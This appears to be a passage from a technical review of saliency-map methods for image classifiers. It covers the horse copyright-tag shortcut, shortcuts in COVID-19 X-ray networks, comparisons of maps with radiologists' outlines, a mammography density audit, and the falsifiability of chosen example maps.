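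The network's LRP map marked the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's marked the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the challenge's organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years.

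People looking at the map noticed a bright spot where nobody expected one and recognised the tag there. Editing the photographs then confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier reported a horse. These edits are single examples, but they are convincing because removing and adding the tag both changed the classifier's answer, and neither test depends on the map being right.

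*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later found the tag using a model that produces many slightly different maps of the same photograph. The tag contributed strongly to "horse" in 95% of them, which the paper presents as confirmation that the classification relies on it. This agreement shows that the maps are stable, but it is weaker evidence about the classifier than cutting out the tag, because a method that always marked lettering would produce equally stable maps.

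The horse case also supports gradient maps less than it supports maps in general, because the method was LRP and the faulty classifier was not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, compared it with the plain gradient on networks that play the video game Breakout. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side. As the networks learned this strategy, LRP assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel. The plain gradient gave the tunnel no weight, and it marked the area around the ball instead of the ball itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the gradient shows where the ball would have to be to change the output most. The gradient maps were correct derivatives, but someone who saw only them would have missed the strategy.

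### The fault that inspection missed

The deep network accepts only square images, so the software padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

They found it with a program they call spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps of a class into groups:

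1. It computes an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It clusters maps that are similar to each other.
4. It looks for large gaps in the clustering's eigenvalues, a sign of clearly separate groups, and presents these groups to the user.

For the horse pictures and the Fisher vector classifier, the program found four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. For the aeroplane pictures, the maps in one group marked the padding. Changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output.

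A person still had to interpret the groups, but no longer had to spot a pattern across thousands of separate pictures. The padding was probably also hard to spot because a blue strip doesn't look out of place next to a blue sky. Similarly, in the experiments with planted cues, maps were better at revealing a tag than at revealing a blurred background.

### Shortcuts in X-rays for COVID-19

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in publications and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US institution. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore distinguished positive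 X-rays from negative ones.

The first warning came from an accuracy test. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to find out why. Their method, expected gradients, is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Here x′ is a randomly chosen COVID-negative X-ray from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The map therefore compares the X-ray with typical negative ones, which avoids choosing a single baseline.

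The maps sometimes marked the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. They also frequently marked the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. To recognise this as a problem, someone had to know that radiologists don't normally diagnose the disease from these areas, and that the two data sources used different styles of marker.

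A bright marker on this kind of map is not proof that the network uses it, because the factor (x − x′) can make a white letter stand out, as it does in integrated gradients. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the logarithm of the predicted odds of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If r of n random swaps have a stronger effect than the marker, then

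p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

| Change to the X-ray | Change in log odds | p |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | −5.63 | 0.001 |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | +13.85 | 0.005 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 0.005 |

In the first row, none of the 1,000 random swaps had as strong an effect as the marker, and in the second only four did. A rise of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million, so changing a small letter was enough to turn a confident negative into a positive. The shoulder test was based on the same maps, which had highlighted the shoulders in positive X-rays, where the shoulders tend to sit higher in the picture.

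The evidence about the image borders is less direct. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the lungs, the markers and the brightness of the borders, and the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the other class. Because these features changed together, the experiment shows that the borders could serve as a cue, but not how much the classifiers relied on them.

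The maps also revealed shortcuts that the accuracy test could not detect. Some shortcuts, such as the position of the patient, work in both datasets, so a network can use them and still do well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, a larger problem than the drop in accuracy had suggested.

Fine detail can help when looking for shortcuts. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM highlighted both clinically relevant areas and possible shortcuts, mostly as broad regions. Pixel-level gradient maps of the same network also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The paper says only that these possibly represent reliance on a shortcut, and highlighting alone doesn't justify a stronger claim.

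### Maps compared with expert outlines

Studies in medical imaging often judge a map by how well it matches an expert's outline of the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods this way, including the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. It used X-rays of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) marked with exact outlines, and X-rays of pneumonia marked with boxes around the affected areas.

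They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve. Pixels are counted as "disease" in order, starting with the map's highest-ranked. At each step, recall is the share of the outlined area found so far, and precision is the share of counted pixels that lie inside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the fraction of the image that the outline covers, so the baseline is higher for the larger pneumonia boxes.

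Arun and colleagues added two comparisons. One was the average of all the expert outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same picture for every patient. The other was a network trained to locate the disease.

| What ranked the pixels | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients with smoothing (lowest) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the expert outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
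| XRAI (highest of the saliency methods) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions by their integrated gradients, was the only method to beat the average outline. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did about as well as the average outline, and the other methods did worse. The average outline uses neither the patient's X-ray nor the classifier, so a map can match it just by marking where the disease usually occurs. Arun and colleagues recommend training a detection or segmentation network to locate disease.

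They also randomised the networks' weights, and guided backpropagation surprisingly passed this test on both datasets. The pass mark may explain why. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps from the trained and random networks was lower than the SSIM between its maps of two different X-rays. Chest X-rays resemble each other, so a method that copies the image produces similar maps for different patients, which makes the test easier to pass. If two patients' maps have an SSIM of 0.7, a method passes even if its maps before and after randomisation have an SSIM of 0.65. A noisy method whose maps of different patients have an SSIM of only 0.15 fails if its maps before and after randomisation have an SSIM of 0.2, though they changed far more.

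Arun and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation's maps of the trained network with its maps of the random one. On the pneumonia data, the trained network's maps located the disease no better (p = 0.6), though training improved the score on pneumothorax. They note that eye specialists in another study had nevertheless rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. XRAI, by contrast, located disease best but failed the randomisation test on both datasets.

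The last tests compared the maps of two networks trained on the same data. For pneumothorax, the SSIM between the maps of two networks of the same design ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while the outputs of two separately trained localisation networks reached 0.976. The localisation networks were bound to agree more, because they had learned to reproduce the same outlines. Low agreement is a practical problem for a doctor whose hospital updates its software, but it doesn't prove the maps are wrong, because two equally accurate classifiers may use different cues.

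### Radiologists as the benchmark

Even experts draw different outlines. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured this by asking one group of radiologists to draw the reference outlines and a separate group to draw outlines for comparison. They tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions, using ensembles of 30 networks. Their first score was the intersection over union:

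IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them

The second was the hit rate, the share of X-rays in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. The two measures can give conflicting results. In one example, a map overlapped the outline of fluid around the lung with an IoU of only 0.078, but its brightest pixel was inside the outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best among the saliency methods. In the preprint's July 2022 version, it was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists by IoU and 29.4% worse by hit rate. Its IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% above theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on conditions that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

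Part of the gap comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the smallest blob that contains it covers 400, the IoU cannot exceed 0.25, even if the network relies only on the lesion. A low IoU may therefore reflect the map's resolution more than its faithfulness. The hit rate avoids this problem, but for lung lesions it was also 65.9% lower than the radiologists'.

The networks recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect. Yet Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. A network may recognise a tube from only part of it, but that alone would not explain why the brightest pixel so often lay outside the device. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether poor localisation comes from the network or the saliency method.

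This difficulty affects every comparison with expert outlines. The outline shows where the disease is, so agreement with it measures plausibility. It measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the whole outlined area and little else. If the COVID-19 network relies on a letter in the corner, a faithful map marks the letter and scores badly, while a map that marks the lungs scores well and hides the fault. Arun and colleagues similarly note that, in their own data, a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, but most of the tube lies outside the outline.

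Saliency maps can agree with expert judgment even when the model is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux's LRP maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but further experiments revealed a bias in the data. Agreement may also hold only for familiar images. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, maps for glaucoma marked the same parts of the optic disc as the medical criteria on one dataset, but on other datasets the agreement disappeared and accuracy fell. The networks may have relied on different areas in those datasets, in which case the maps correctly reflected the change, but the paper also lists gradient saturation as a possible cause.

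### A mammography audit with controls

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) compared saliency maps with lesion outlines to test whether the maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, and can hide them. The study used 1,345 mammograms with a malignant lesion and three types of convolutional network, and produced the maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

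One score was a hit rate that allowed the brightest point to be up to 5 mm from the lesion. The other compared the saliency inside and outside the lesion:

energy lift = log₂ (saliency per pixel in the lesion / saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast)

If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 8% of the saliency, the ratio of saliency per unit area inside the lesion to that outside it is (0.08/0.02)/(0.92/0.98) = 4.3, or about 2.1 bits. A uniform map scores 0 bits for any lesion size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio.

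Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% of those in dense ones. The table shows differences in energy lift, where a negative number means the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Map | Dense minus non-dense | Beyond the filter's difference | After adjusting for the kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | −0.18 | +0.10 |
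| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.83 | −0.56 |
| Conspicuity filter (no classifier) | −0.44 | | |

The conspicuity filter subtracts a strongly blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. Like the edge detector in the randomisation experiments, it shows how much of the result the image alone can produce. The filter's difference was −0.44 bits, which means that lesions in dense breasts stand out less. All three saliency methods had larger differences than the filter, but after Jaheen corrected for the number of comparisons, only occlusion's remained significantly larger (p = 0.0125).

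The second control used randomised networks. Their maps had no density gap, and the gap for trained networks was larger by 0.84 bits with Grad-CAM and by 0.67 bits with integrated gradients, which Jaheen tested on one of the three network types. Both differences were significant after correction. The gap therefore depends on what the networks have learned, not just on their architecture and the mammograms.

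The two groups also had different types of cancer. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and they scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. This difference in lesion type accounts for roughly 0.269 × 1.81 = 0.49 bits. After Jaheen adjusted for lesion type, size and similar factors, only occlusion had a significant gap, mostly because of one network type, and that gap was no longer significant when the adjustment could differ between saliency methods.

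The most useful addition is a direct test of whether the networks use the lesion. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measured the drop in the network's output, and subtracted the average drop for patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference was 0.34 logits lower in dense breasts, so the networks relied less on the cancer there. A faithful map should therefore mark the cancer less strongly in dense breasts, and part of the poorer agreement between the maps and the lesions may accurately reflect what the networks use.

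Jaheen also ran the ROAD removal test. In 94% to 99% of the mammograms, removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked first. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, but it means the maps contained some information about the networks. The audit covered digitised film from a single dataset, and every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the numbers may not apply to screening with modern equipment.

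### How applied papers present their maps

Many applied papers use saliency maps to support a claim about a new classifier, and the evidence they offer varies widely. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) introduces a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.52% accuracy. Its summary supports the accuracy figure with five training runs and tests on two further datasets. The summary also says Grad-CAM evidence indicates that the predictions rest on the diseased parts of the leaf rather than the background, but gives no number for this.

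Mandal and colleagues criticise earlier studies of plant disease for showing selected heatmaps without measuring their agreement with expert annotations. Measuring agreement would be an improvement because it would cover more than a few chosen leaves, but it would still measure only plausibility. To support a claim about what the predictions rest on, researchers need to change the image, for example by replacing the soil behind the leaf or covering the diseased spots, and check how the predictions change.

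Other recent papers include such tests. Two of the same researchers, Ahmed and Syfullah, used deletion and insertion scores for their sign-language network in 2026. The 2026 study of breast MRI scans compared several ways of removing patches, and the 2025 paper that introduced the HiT classifier included a randomisation test. These examples show that the tests are practical in applied work, but not how common they are.

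Some studies do more than show a few chosen maps but less than a full test. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis in X-rays of immigrants and refugees, examined a small selection of Grad-CAM and XRAI maps and called this step exploratory because it had no boxes drawn by experts to compare them with. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 50 randomly selected maps from each of three datasets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 150 Grad-CAM maps of a three-dimensional ResNet, 37 marked the correct slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion, so showing only a few of those 37 would have given a very different impression.

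Some papers treat generating maps as a test in itself. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues for the point that accuracy on external data is not enough. It then reports verifying the model's interpretability by generating plain-gradient maps, and describes which signs of disease the model responded to. DeGrave and colleagues had used their maps to decide what to test next, and the evidence for their conclusion came from swapping the markers.

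### Chosen pictures and hypotheses

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that research on explaining neural networks relies too much on intuitions from individual examples. It uses saliency methods as one of two case studies and calls for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Pictures that an author chose because they fit a hypothesis can't show that the hypothesis is wrong.

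Suppose the developers of the horse classifier falsely claim that it ignores copyright tags, and suppose a perfect saliency method marks the tag in every picture that has one. About 80% of the horse pictures have no tag, so the developers could fill a figure with six maps that support their claim. Even if they chose six pictures at random, the chance that none had a tag would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. With thirty random pictures, it would be about 0.1%. A large enough random sample can therefore show that the claim is false, provided that the saliency method is faithful and the developers say beforehand what would count as evidence against the claim.

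Defenders of saliency maps usually reply that the pictures are for finding hypotheses, not testing them. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to detect that the classifier focuses on the copyright tag. This is a good defence of looking at maps, since a hypothesis can come from anywhere, even a picture chosen because it looked strange. If the map is wrong, the only harm is that someone edits a photograph unnecessarily to test the hypothesis.

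The reply does not cover the more common use of maps, in which an author shows highlighted objects to reassure the reader. A map that looks right doesn't suggest a specific edit the way a strange one does, such as cutting out the tag. A fault like the aeroplane padding can go unnoticed even after someone has inspected maps for every class.
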